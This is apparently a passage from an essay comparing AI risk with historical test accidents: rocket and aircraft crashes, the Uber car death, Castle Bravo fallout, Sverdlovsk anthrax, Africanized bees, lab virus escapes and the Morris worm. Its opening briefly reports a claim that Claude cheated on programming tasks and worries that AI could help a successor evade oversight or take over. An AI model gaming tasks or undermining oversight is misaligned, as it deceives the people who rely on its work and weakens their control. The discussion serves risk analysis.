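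The book answers that an AI smart enough to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust. A commenter on the post objected, more practically, that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take about an hour. People can check whether a program works, but it is much harder to tell whether alignment research is honest or is helping the next system evade oversight. The plan depends on the first generation of AI systems being trustworthy, and nobody has yet shown how to achieve that.

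Yudkowsky has since replied to critics who say that developers can learn from weaker systems. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he agrees that they can, but doubts that they will learn enough. His examples include NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Developers who move cautiously from one generation of AI to the next could fail in the same way if the mistake is in the part meant to catch mistakes.

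Viking 1 is also evidence for the other side, since it was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed successfully and ran for six years. Yudkowsky would say that NASA understood the physics, whereas AI developers understand very little of what goes on inside their models. That is a good reason to expect failure on a first trial, but it does not establish how likely failure is. One commenter on his essay called the disagreement quantitative, because it depends on how much of what developers learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones. That can't be estimated from stories about space probes. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes the book's arguments as compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere from 10% to 90%.

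## Who was killed when rockets, aircraft and vehicles failed in testing

The first premise of the argument from past test accidents is that almost everyone they harmed was either an insider or a bystander close to the test. This is a claim about both who the victims were and where they were.

The table below covers ten fatal accidents. Passengers on a trial flight count as insiders, and spectators at an air show count as bystanders. Distances are measured from the launch pad or airfield where the test began. Where sources disagree, the range is given in brackets.

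| Date | Machine | Insiders killed | Bystanders killed | Farthest death from pad or airfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1930 | R101 airship | 48 | 0 | About 350 km, aboard |
| March 1939 | Boeing Stratoliner airliner | 10 | 0 | About 80 km, aboard |
| February 1943 | XB-29 bomber | 11 (10–11) | 21 (20–31) | About 6 km |
| September 1952 | DH.110 fighter | 2 | 29 (28–29) | Inside the airfield |
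| October 1960 | R-16 missile | 92 (60–150) | 0 | Just outside the pad's perimeter |
| June 1973 | Tu-144 airliner | 6 (6–8) | 8 (7–8) | About 8 km |
| May 1978 | Tu-144 airliner, later version | 2 | 0 | Tens of km, aboard |
| February 1996 | Long March 3B rocket | 2 | 4 (2 to hundreds) | 2–3 km |
| August 2003 | VLS-1 rocket | 21 | 0 | On the pad |
| March 2018 | Uber self-driving car | 0 | 1 | Beside the car, on a public road |
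| **Total** | | **194** | **63** | |

### Accidents that killed only insiders

The British government airship R101 crashed near Beauvais in northern France on a proving flight to Karachi, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard, including Lord Thomson, the air minister. According to *The R101 Story* (2015), a history based on official files, the airship's structure weighed 110 tons instead of the specified 90. To gain lift, the builders inserted an extra bay and loosened the wiring around the gasbags, which then rubbed against the frame. Thomson had already made travel plans and insisted on leaving on schedule.

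The airship R101 carried 12 passengers and 42 crew, according to This Day in Aviation's *5 October 1930*. One of its engineers, T. R. Cave-Browne-Cave, later wrote that an airship under test should never carry more than a dozen passengers, and those only as expert observers. R101's passengers were within that number but included a cabinet minister. A crash can't kill more insiders in flight than are aboard, and most prototypes carry far fewer people than R101's 54. The Stratoliner crash killed ten, including Dutch visitors assessing the aircraft. In 1978 a Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner, crashed on a test flight and killed two flight engineers, according to RFE/RL.

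Rockets without a crew can still kill many insiders, because people have to work on them before launch. Brazil's VLS-1 satellite launcher caught fire at the Alcântara launch centre three days before its planned lift-off. Agência Brasil's *Spontaneous ignition caused accident at Alcântara* (2003) reported that one of its four motors had ignited, killing all 21 engineers and technicians who were on the pad making final preparations. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Radiograph of a tragedy* explains that investigators traced the ignition to an electrical current or a static discharge but never found what had set it off. They also blamed shortages of staff and materials.

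### The R-16 at Baikonur

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* uses memoirs and declassified documents to reconstruct an accident with the R-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile. The men in charge hoped to launch the first R-16 before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November 1960. Technicians fuelled it on 23 October at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan. Everyone without a task should then have left the area, but about 150 people stayed, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. The officers responsible for safety at the range could not bring themselves to enforce the rule against their own commander.

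The missile was leaking more than 140 drops of fuel a minute, and nobody had written a procedure for draining it. That evening a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes and let propellant into the first-stage pipes. The missile could now stay fuelled for only two days, and draining it would have made it unusable for another attempt. The team kept going and replaced valves and electrical parts while the missile was fully fuelled.

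The next day brought another delay. Nedelin left the viewing stand, 800 metres away, and sat on a chair within 20 metres of the missile. By 18:45, half an hour before the planned launch, about 250 people were around the pad. One switch controlled the order in which the missile's systems started, and somebody had left it in its post-launch position after a series of tests. The batteries were already on when the crew moved the switch back to zero, which opened a valve and fired the second-stage engine. The flame burned into the full fuel tank below.

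The fireball was up to 120 metres across. People who ran from it had to climb the perimeter fence and cross melting tar, and some jumped into wells and suffocated on propellant fumes. The chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, survived because a general had invited him for a cigarette a few minutes earlier. People 50 kilometres away could see the flashes, but all the deaths were at the pad or just beyond its fence. Thirty soldiers from the viewing site formed the first rescue party.

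An official list made that week recorded 74 people killed on the pad. Another 16 died of their injuries, and searchers found two more bodies outside the perimeter, which makes 92, but this total is uncertain. RussianSpaceWeb puts the military dead at 74 but also reports that 84 soldiers and officers were buried in the mass grave, which is inconsistent. A state commission in 1994 counted 78 dead, while The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. Secrecy added to the uncertainty. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash, officials told the other families to give the same explanation, and the official press did not mention the explosion until 1989.

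One of the dead, Evgeny Ostashev, ran tests of a different missile and had come to the pad to get Nedelin's signature on paperwork. He was, strictly speaking, a bystander, but the table counts everyone on the pad as an insider because reclassifying one person would make almost no difference.

### The XB-29 in Seattle

After the Stratoliner crash in 1939, the test pilot Eddie Allen argued that manufacturers should do more research on the ground before flying a new design. Boeing agreed and hired him to direct its flight research, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington state history. Three years later Allen was testing the XB-29, the prototype of the B-29 bomber, and its engines kept catching fire. By late December 1942 the first prototype had made 23 flights and gone through 16 engine changes. On 30 December an engine of the second prototype caught fire, and Allen landed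 the plane with smoke pouring into the cabin. He wanted more ground tests, but the air force needed the bomber for the war, so the test flights continued.

On 18 February 1943 Allen took off from Boeing Field in Seattle with full fuel tanks to measure the aircraft's climb and engine cooling. Eight minutes later an engine caught fire. The crew put it out, or thought they had, and turned back. According to Aviation Safety Network, a database of air accidents, Allen could have landed straight away with a tailwind, but the bomber was heavy and the runway was short. With the fire apparently out, Allen chose to circle and land into the wind, which took the bomber over the city.

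The fire had spread inside the wing, where fuel was leaking from a badly placed filler cap. As the aircraft crossed the shore of Lake Washington, people on the ground heard an explosion. The radio operator told Allen that the wing spar was "burning badly". Three men jumped, but they were too low for their parachutes to open. About a minute after the explosion, the bomber struck a power line and crashed into the Frye meat-packing plant, about five kilometres short of the runway.

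The crash killed everyone aboard and 20 plant workers. A firefighter also died after breathing gas from the plant's broken refrigeration system. More people could easily have died, since most of the staff were due back from lunch two minutes later, according to a history by the firefighters' union.

Death counts vary even for this crash. *1943 — Feb 18, USAAF Boeing XB-29 crash into Frye Packing Plant* (Blanchard, 2024) compares a dozen sources whose totals run from 30 to 41. The highest comes from a book that reports 30 dead plant workers but names only 20, so Blanchard suspects a typing error. Some lower counts omit the firefighter, and some put ten people aboard instead of eleven. The usual figure is 32, which The Seattle Times' *How a top-secret tragedy helped give rise to the popular Frye* (2002) divides into 11 crew, 20 workers and the firefighter.

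### Air shows and a public road

Two more prototypes killed bystanders at air shows. The DH.110, a British jet fighter, broke up in front of the crowd at Farnborough in 1952, and wreckage fell on people standing on a small hill inside the airfield. Aviation Safety Network lists 31 deaths, including 29 spectators and the two crew, while the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1952* gives a total of 30.

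At the Paris Air Show in 1973, a Tu-144 went into a dive, broke up as the crew tried to pull out, and fell on the town of Goussainville. Most accounts give six dead aboard and eight in the town, but RFE/RL gives eight crew and Los Angeles Times' *Soviet MIG-29 Crashes at Paris Air Show* gives 13 deaths in total. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-144S CCCP-77102, Sunday 3 June 1973*, engineers had disabled a limit on how far the control surfaces could move to make the display more impressive than Concorde's. RFE/RL says that nobody has ever confirmed the cause, and that some people blame a French fighter for flying too close.

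It is debatable whether a display flight counts as a test. The table includes both accidents because the aircraft were still in development, but the crews were flying to impress an audience as much as to learn anything. They also flew over thousands of people, which few test flights do.

Uber's accident in 2018 was different because the test site was a public road. One of the company's experimental cars was driving itself at night through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The employee at the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone and was not hurt in the crash.

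### How many villagers died at Xichang

The most important dispute is over the deaths caused by China's Long March 3B, which crashed on its first flight, from the Xichang launch centre in Sichuan, on 15 February 1996. It tipped over two seconds after lift-off, flew sideways down the valley and hit a hillside 1,850 metres from the pad, close to the centre's main gate. China first reported four deaths and later raised the figure to six, with 57 injured. *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*, in The Space Review, quotes a Chinese documentary in which one of the rocket's deputy chief designers said two of the launch crew had died and two or three villagers were rumoured to have died too. The table subtracts those two engineers from the official six and counts the other four as bystanders.

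Some Western witnesses think the true number is far higher. Smithsonian magazine's *Disaster at Xichang* reports that Bruce Campbell, an American safety specialist who was there to help launch the satellite, saw dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, gathering at the main gate to watch the launch. Another American engineer wrote that every house in the village outside the gate "for several hundred meters was leveled". By the time Campbell reached the area, it was full of soldiers, and the Americans suspected that they were removing bodies. The article suggests that hundreds of people could easily have died.

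*Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)* (Chen) uses village populations to argue against a death toll in the hundreds. Only Mayelin, about a kilometre from the crash, was close enough and large enough to lose that many people. It probably had between 500 and 1,000 residents in 1996, so 500 deaths would have nearly emptied it, but it had about 1,200 registered residents by 2007 and 1,600 by 2010. Farmers told journalists that the launch centre had been moving them out before launches since 1984, sometimes by showing a film at the school. The crowd at the gate had gathered hours before lift-off, so there was time to move it.

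Campbell noticed on a later visit that the village beside the centre had disappeared. Chen reports that the authorities moved one village, Bayi, after the accident, which might explain what Campbell saw. Chen's case seems stronger, mainly because nobody has produced the names, graves or grieving relatives that a much higher death toll would leave. Their absence does not prove that the official count is right, and Chen accepts that more than six people may have died.

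### What the bystander share is worth

Of the 257 people killed in the accidents in the table, 63 were bystanders, or about 25%, but this share depends heavily on disputed death counts. It falls to 20% if 150 people died at Baikonur and rises to 28% if 60 did. If 500 villagers died at Xichang, which is unlikely, bystanders would make up about three quarters of the dead.

The choice of cases affects bystanders' share of the deaths just as much. The share would be 38% without the R-16 explosion, because that accident accounts for almost half the insiders killed, and 12% without the two air shows. The list also deliberately includes five accidents that killed bystanders and five that did not, so it can't be used to estimate how common either kind is.

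These are also famous accidents. A bomber that hits a city factory gets books and an exhibition, while a test pilot who dies alone in a desert, as a great many have, gets a paragraph in a local newspaper. The missing cases are therefore probably crashes that killed one or two crew members, and including them would lower the bystander share. Secrecy may also inflate that share, since the deaths of soldiers on a closed range are easier to hide than those of factory workers in Seattle. But officials who control access to a site can also undercount villagers, as Campbell suspected they had done at Xichang.

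A better estimate would need to include every fatal test accident of one kind over a fixed period, such as all those involving aircraft that American manufacturers tested between 1940 and 1970. Searching only for flights labelled as tests would miss some accidents. Aviation Safety Network files the XB-29 crash under "Military" and the Tu-144 crash in Paris under "Demo/Airshow/Display". Those two crashes account for 29 of the bystander deaths in the table.

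It is also hard to say when testing ends and service begins. Flight International reported that a Long March 2E rocket killed six people on the ground in January 1995. That model had been carrying satellites for paying customers for several years, so the accident is not in the table, but it might have been included under a stricter standard for when a rocket is ready for service.

A list of fatal accidents also cannot show how dangerous testing is, because it leaves out most failed tests, which kill nobody.

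### Starship debris over the Caribbean

In 2025 a rocket test caused trouble much further from its launch site than any accident in the table. On 16 January SpaceX launched an early version of Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, from the southern tip of Texas. Its upper stage broke up near the Turks and Caicos Islands, about 2,600 kilometres from the pad. Airliners over the Caribbean turned back or circled until controllers thought it was safe to continue. Islanders found debris on beaches and roads, and one piece damaged a car.

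It happened again on 6 March. This time the US Federal Aviation Administration briefly stopped departures to several Florida airports, including Miami and Orlando, and estimated that the debris disrupted about 240 flights. Neither accident injured anyone.

Starship's upper stage was travelling at more than 20,000 kilometres an hour when it broke up, so its fragments carried on along its path for hundreds of kilometres. The Long March 3B, by contrast, failed within seconds of lift-off and hit a hillside less than two kilometres away. Most of the harm from Starship was flight delays, which controllers imposed to keep aircraft away from the debris. If a fragment had hit a full airliner, a test launched from Texas could have killed hundreds of bystanders in the Caribbean.

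### "Mostly insiders" and "always nearby"

Insiders make up three quarters of the deaths in the table, and probably a larger share of all deaths in the history of testing such machines. But that share is a poor guide to any particular accident. In all five accidents that killed bystanders, more bystanders than insiders died. A prototype carries few people, so when it comes down among the public, the crew is usually the smaller group. Those five accidents are a better guide than the average to how bad a test accident could get.

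"Always nearby" is better supported. No bystander in the table died more than about eight kilometres from the pad or airfield, or more than about a kilometre from the wreckage. The people who died further away were aboard the machine. Ten chosen cases are weak evidence for "always", but there is also a physical reason to expect it, because a falling machine can only hurt people where it or its fragments land. Starship showed that debris can land far from the pad when the machine is fast enough. Even so, its debris fell along one strip of ocean and islands, and could not have caused deaths on several continents.

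Aircraft accidents have harmed whoever was underneath, whatever country they lived in. The eight people killed on the ground in Goussainville lived in France, which had no part in building the Tu-144. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the damage from badly regulated AI, by contrast, to fall mainly on the country that took the risk.

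## Tests and experiments whose harm spread far

Several tests and experiments have released radioactive dust or living things, which can travel much further than the wreckage of a rocket or an aircraft. Wind carried the fallout from one bomb test over hundreds of kilometres, but the fallout thinned out on the way because the amount was fixed. Viruses, bees and a computer worm multiplied as they spread.

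Two of the seven cases in the table below are not strictly development accidents. The plant at Sverdlovsk was producing a weapon rather than testing one, and the laboratories where people caught SARS were studying viruses, not developing a product. Both cases are still good evidence of how far pathogens can travel.

| Date | What escaped | What people were trying to do | How far serious harm reached | Human deaths | What ended it |
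|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1954 | Fallout from Castle Bravo | Test a hydrogen bomb | About 180 km to the worst-hit islanders | 1 that year; later cancers uncertain | The fallout settled and decayed |
| 1957 | African honeybees | Breed a better honeybee | South and North America | About 1,000, by a common estimate | Nothing, though cold winters limit their range |
| 1977 | H1N1 influenza | Probably test a vaccine or study the virus | Worldwide | Very uncertain, perhaps hundreds of thousands | Another strain displaced it in 2009 |
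| April 1979 | Anthrax spores from Sverdlovsk | Produce a weapon | 4 km for people, 50 km for livestock | At least 66 | The spores settled |
| November 1988 | The Morris worm | Expose security flaws | Mostly within the United States | 0 | Software fixes, within days |
| September 1995 | A rabbit virus | Test a form of pest control | Across Australia | 0 | Nothing; it still circulates |
| 2003–2004 | The SARS virus | Study viruses | Beijing and one patient's home town | 1 | Isolation and quarantine |

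### Fallout from the Castle Bravo bomb

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected an explosion of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons and says the bomb used a new kind of fuel. The usual explanation is that the designers thought one form of lithium in that fuel would add almost nothing to the blast, but the full reasons for the error are still classified.

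The contamination was due partly to the size of the explosion and partly to the bomb going off at the surface. The fireball sucked up about ten million tons of crushed coral and coated it with radioactive material, and much of this soon fell back to earth. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961 was more than three times as powerful but produced far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground. A 6-megaton explosion on the same reef would probably have contaminated some of the same islands.

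Bravo's planners had not evacuated those islands beforehand. A 1952 hydrogen bomb test had produced relatively little fallout, so they thought people could stay. The US government later claimed that an unexpected change in the wind had carried Bravo's fallout to the islanders. A 2013 report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency rejected that explanation and blamed the huge mass of debris.

A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was about 130 kilometres east of the test and 23 kilometres outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep spies away rather than to protect health. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, fallout reached the boat an hour and a half after the explosion. Later research put the crew's exposure at about 290 roentgens, when the limit for American nuclear workers was 3.9. All 23 men were contaminated, and one, Aikichi Kuboyama, died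 that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have worsened.

Radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, about 180 kilometres from the test, some five hours after the explosion. Many people thought it was snow, and they played in it and ate it. The Americans took two days to evacuate them. In total they moved 236 islanders, as well as 28 of their own military personnel from another island. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957, but the atoll was still seriously contaminated, and in 1985 a Greenpeace ship took more than 300 of them to another island.

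The long-term harm fell steeply with distance, even within the Marshall Islands. National Security Archive also cites US National Cancer Institute estimates that 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae might be due to American nuclear tests there, compared with 1.6% among all Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. These estimates cover the whole series of tests, so Bravo's share is smaller.

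Traces of Bravo's fallout reached Australia, India, Japan, the United States and Europe, and an American cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan. If even a tiny dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer, Bravo may have killed people on several continents, but nobody could tell their cancers from ordinary ones. Doctors could identify harm only in one region of the Pacific. Bravo therefore does not count as a case of worldwide harm, though it harmed distant bystanders far more than any accident with a rocket or an aircraft under test.

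Anger over Bravo spread much further than the dangerous fallout did. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called on countries to stop testing, and the protests helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

### The anthrax plume at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. It came from Compound 19, a military plant in the city, though Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, describe the plant as a spore production facility and say that routine maintenance had compromised its air filters. According to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed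 a clogged filter without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate relatives. They worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Further along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

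Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for military reservists at a base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores escaped that Monday.

They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Witnesses put the number of dead at about 105, and one article put it as high as a thousand. The count of 66 has much better support, because the names on the compensation list largely matched those on the graves and in the pathologists' notes.

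The same team calculated that the dose along the centre of the plume fell to a fortieth between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the plant. The cloud widened as it travelled, so more people breathed in the smaller doses, and the total dose across its width fell only to a quarter. About 2% of the workers at a pipe factory nearly 3 kilometres from the plant fell ill. The whole release probably weighed less than a gram and may have weighed only a few milligrams.

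If the wind had carried the plume over more crowded districts, it could have killed several times as many people as the 66 who died. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown the other way, over the main part of the city. That estimate seems much too high, because even 200,000 deaths would have been a sixth of the population, and most people directly under the actual plume never fell ill.

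Because anthrax rarely spreads between people, new infections largely stopped once the cloud passed. People kept falling ill for about six weeks because spores can survive in the lungs for a long time before causing disease. The city vaccinated tens of thousands of residents, but the outbreak would have ended even without the vaccinations.

### How the reproduction number works

An infectious disease can keep spreading long after the original leak has stopped. Whether the outbreak grows depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case causes. For fallout and anthrax spores, R is practically zero.

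Suppose a technician catches a virus in a laboratory and R is 0.8. The technician infects 0.8 people on average, they infect 0.64, and so on, with each generation smaller than the last. The average total, including the technician, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases.

If R is 2, each generation of cases is on average twice as large as the one before. The tenth generation after the technician averages 2¹⁰, or 1,024 cases, not counting earlier generations. An influenza generation lasts about three days, so ten generations take about a month.

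These figures are averages, and even a virus with an R of 2 can die out by luck. The technician might live alone and spend the infectious week in bed. The simplest assumption is that the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. With an average of 2, each case then has a chance of e⁻², or about 14%, of infecting nobody.

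The outbreak can also die out later, after two or three generations. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one case eventually dies out. This happens only if every chain of infection that the first case starts also dies out, so

q = e^(2(q − 1)).

The solution below 1 is about 0.20, so roughly one escape in five dies out even if nobody tries to stop it. The rest keep growing until people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect.

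R therefore depends on circumstances as well as on the virus. It falls when doctors isolate patients, and it is lower where most people are immune. The same reasoning applies to anything that reproduces. For bees, R is the average number of new colonies each colony founds, and for a computer worm, it is the average number of other machines each infected machine infects.

### SARS infections that died out

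The worldwide epidemic of SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, ended in July 2003. Within a year, six people had caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

In Singapore, a graduate student working on West Nile virus caught SARS from contaminated samples. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the laboratory had poor records and faulty equipment, and the student had too little training. The student had contact with 84 people at home, at work and in hospital, but infected none of them. In Taiwan, a military scientist hurrying to leave for a conference caught SARS while cleaning up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to Singapore. None of the passengers or airline staff caught the disease.

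The SARS outbreak in Beijing was more serious. A graduate student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in March 2004. She did not work with SARS, and nobody has established how she caught it. She travelled home by train, and her mother caught the disease while looking after her and died. A nurse who treated the student in hospital also caught it and infected five more people. Three other researchers at the institute caught SARS separately, two in February and one in April, but infected nobody else. By the official count, the authorities had quarantined 747 people by the end of April.

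Five of the six laboratory SARS infections led to no further cases, and the other led to seven. Luck alone could easily explain why the five didn't spread, so they are weak evidence that the laboratories' precautions worked. In the 2003 epidemic, a few patients infected dozens of people each, while most infected nobody. If patients infect two people on average, and spread is as uneven as researchers estimated for Singapore in 2003, about two thirds of patients infect nobody, and more than four in five escapes die out without any intervention.

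Quarantine probably mattered more for the student and the nurse in Beijing. SARS was relatively easy to contain because people rarely carried it without symptoms, so doctors could usually find those who were spreading it. The virus that causes COVID-19 often spreads from people who feel well, so isolating patients is much less effective against it.

Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 accidental leaks from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 80% led to cases in the community and 41% to deaths. The shares for all leaks are probably lower, since a leak that gives one technician a mild fever and infects nobody else is unlikely to be reported. The list also includes accidents in routine production as well as in development. For example, it counts the Cutter Laboratories polio vaccine that contained live virus in 1955, although the US government had already licensed that vaccine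 for general use.

In 2005, laboratories on several continents received a potential pandemic virus in the post by mistake. It was in test panels, sets of samples whose contents the sender knows, which laboratories use to check that their staff can identify viruses correctly. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that the panels went to laboratories in 18 countries and contained H2N2, an influenza virus that had not circulated since 1968. Anyone younger than 37 would have had no immunity to it. Health agencies told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no infections are known.

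### The bees that escaped in Brazil

In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought queen honeybees to Brazil from southern and eastern Africa. Brazilian beekeepers used European bees, which made little honey in the tropics. African bees defend their nests much more fiercely than European bees, but Kerr hoped that a cross between the two would be productive and still gentle.

Kerr kept the colonies near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo. Grids on the hives let the workers out but were too narrow for the queens. In the usual account, a visiting beekeeper removed the grids in 1957, and 26 swarms escaped with their queens.

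A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming, when a queen leaves with some of the workers to found a new nest. African colonies swarm more often than European ones. Their males also mated with European queens, so African traits spread through the hives of beekeepers who had never wanted them. The bees advanced hundreds of kilometres a year and reached Panama in 1982 and Mexico in 1986. In October 1990 they arrived in Texas, about 7,700 kilometres from Rio Claro.

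By a common estimate, Africanized honey bees have killed about 1,000 people. They have also killed dogs and farm animals. Their venom is no stronger than that of European bees, but a person who disturbs a nest may be stung hundreds of times.

The United States had more than thirty years' warning before the bees arrived. In the late 1980s American and Mexican officials set traps across the narrow part of southern Mexico, but at best this slowed the bees. Cold winters have done more to limit them in Argentina and the United States. Brazilian beekeepers eventually learned to manage the new bees, and many now prefer them because they make plenty of honey and resist disease. The total harm is hard to judge because the escape gave Brazil something close to the productive tropical bee Kerr had wanted.

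The accident caused deaths on two continents, which comes close to worldwide harm. It also shows that an escape can be impossible to reverse even when it is slow and visible.

### The rabbit virus on Wardang Island

European rabbits are a serious pest in Australia, where they damage farmland and native vegetation. In the 1990s, scientists there were testing a virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which affects only European rabbits and usually kills them within 60 hours. After several years of laboratory tests, the scientists began a trial in quarantine compounds on Wardang Island, 4 kilometres off the coast of South Australia.

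Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, trace the escape almost day by day. The virus began to spread between pens on 23 September 1995 and probably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area the next day. It reached the mainland on about 1 October, but nobody found a dead rabbit there until 12 October. It had reached two places more than 300 kilometres from the island by 22 October, and possibly as early as 12 or 13 October.

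Effler (2015), in *Australia's War against Rabbits*, notes that officials had prepared a programme, Operation Garter, for an unplanned outbreak on the mainland. The plan failed to contain the virus, perhaps because it had been spreading for eleven days before officials knew it was there.

Flies probably carried the virus out. The pens could hold rabbits but not blowflies, which could carry live virus for up to nine days after feeding on an infected carcass and leave it on plants that other rabbits ate.

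Rabbit numbers fell by about 60% across the country, and by more in dry areas. No person caught the disease, and the government began using the virus officially in 1996. The escape embarrassed the institutions involved, but it had roughly the effect they had hoped a planned release would have. That was possible partly because they had spent years checking that the virus infected only European rabbits. If it had also killed native animals, nobody could have removed it from the wild.

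People also spread the virus further on purpose. In 1997 a New Zealand farmer allegedly smuggled it in from Australia, and other farmers reportedly used kitchen blenders to make infected "rabbit smoothies" instead of helping their government control it. This was misuse rather than an accident, but it shows that containment can fail because somebody wants what escaped.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a computer worm on 2 November 1988. He wanted to show how weak security was on the early internet, and he meant the worm to spread widely without being noticed. It got into machines by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common programs, including one that handled email.

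Morris knew that many copies of the worm would slow a machine down, so he made each new copy check whether another was already there. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by faking a reply to that check, so he programmed one copy in seven to keep running whatever the reply. That proportion was far too high. Copies piled up, and within hours many machines were too slow to use.

The Morris worm is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, but this figure began as a rough guess. Nearly all of the infected computers were in the United States, where most of the network was. The worm destroyed no files, but it interrupted work, and staff spent hours removing it. A US appeals court later put the cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

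Morris soon realised that something had gone wrong. A friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and sent out fixes, and the worst was over within a few days. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, which also cut them off from the emailed fixes.

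Morris's break-ins were deliberate, so only the slowdown counts as an accident, and a court convicted him of a computer crime in 1990. An earlier experiment at Xerox's research laboratory in California was more clearly an accident. In the late 1970s John Shoch and Jon Hupp were testing worms as a way to share a long calculation among idle computers. They left a small worm running overnight, and by morning something had corrupted it and about 100 machines had crashed. An emergency command they had built in stopped every copy, and the damage stayed inside Xerox because the worm could run only on the company's network.

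Of these cases, the Morris worm is probably the closest to an AI agent loose on the internet, at least if the agent can copy itself. The worm spread across the United States in hours, whereas the bees took a year to cover a few hundred kilometres. The repair was also quick, partly because people who understood the software could study a captured copy and send everyone the same fix.

### The influenza of 1977

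An H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China in May 1977. It soon reached the Soviet Union, and by early 1978 it was in the United States and spreading around the world. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people twenty years earlier, when another type replaced it. Most of those who fell ill were under about 21, because older people had been exposed to H1N1 before it disappeared.

Dhawan and colleagues describe the illness as mild in young people, with most of the excess deaths among older people. Writers often cite a figure of 700,000 deaths worldwide, but estimates vary a great deal. The virus circulated every few winters, alongside the existing H3N2 type, until the 2009 pandemic strain displaced it.

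When H1N1 influenza reappeared, its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass from person to person, so the genes should have changed considerably if the virus had been spreading unnoticed since the 1950s. The obvious explanation is that somebody had kept a sample in a freezer. The paper estimates from the few genetic differences that the virus left storage about a year before anyone detected it.

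Dhawan and colleagues think that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine centre may have thawed an old H1N1 strain around the middle of 1976, when scientists had a new reason to work on H1N1. Early that year a related virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the US government began preparing to vaccinate the whole country. In April a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from the New Jersey virus. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* says that they wrote this warning because several investigators outside Western Europe were planning to make and test such vaccines.

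Many of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures. Researchers select for this trait when they make live influenza vaccines, because it weakens the virus in the warmth of the lungs. Some samples lacked the trait, which would fit a virus that escaped while researchers were still selecting for it.

There are some reasons to doubt that the virus came from a laboratory. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and nobody has named the laboratory or produced its records. Some scientists proposed that the virus had survived in an animal or in ice. A 2006 paper seemed to support survival in ice with influenza samples from meltwater in Siberian lakes, but critics showed two years later that those samples were contaminated with a laboratory strain.

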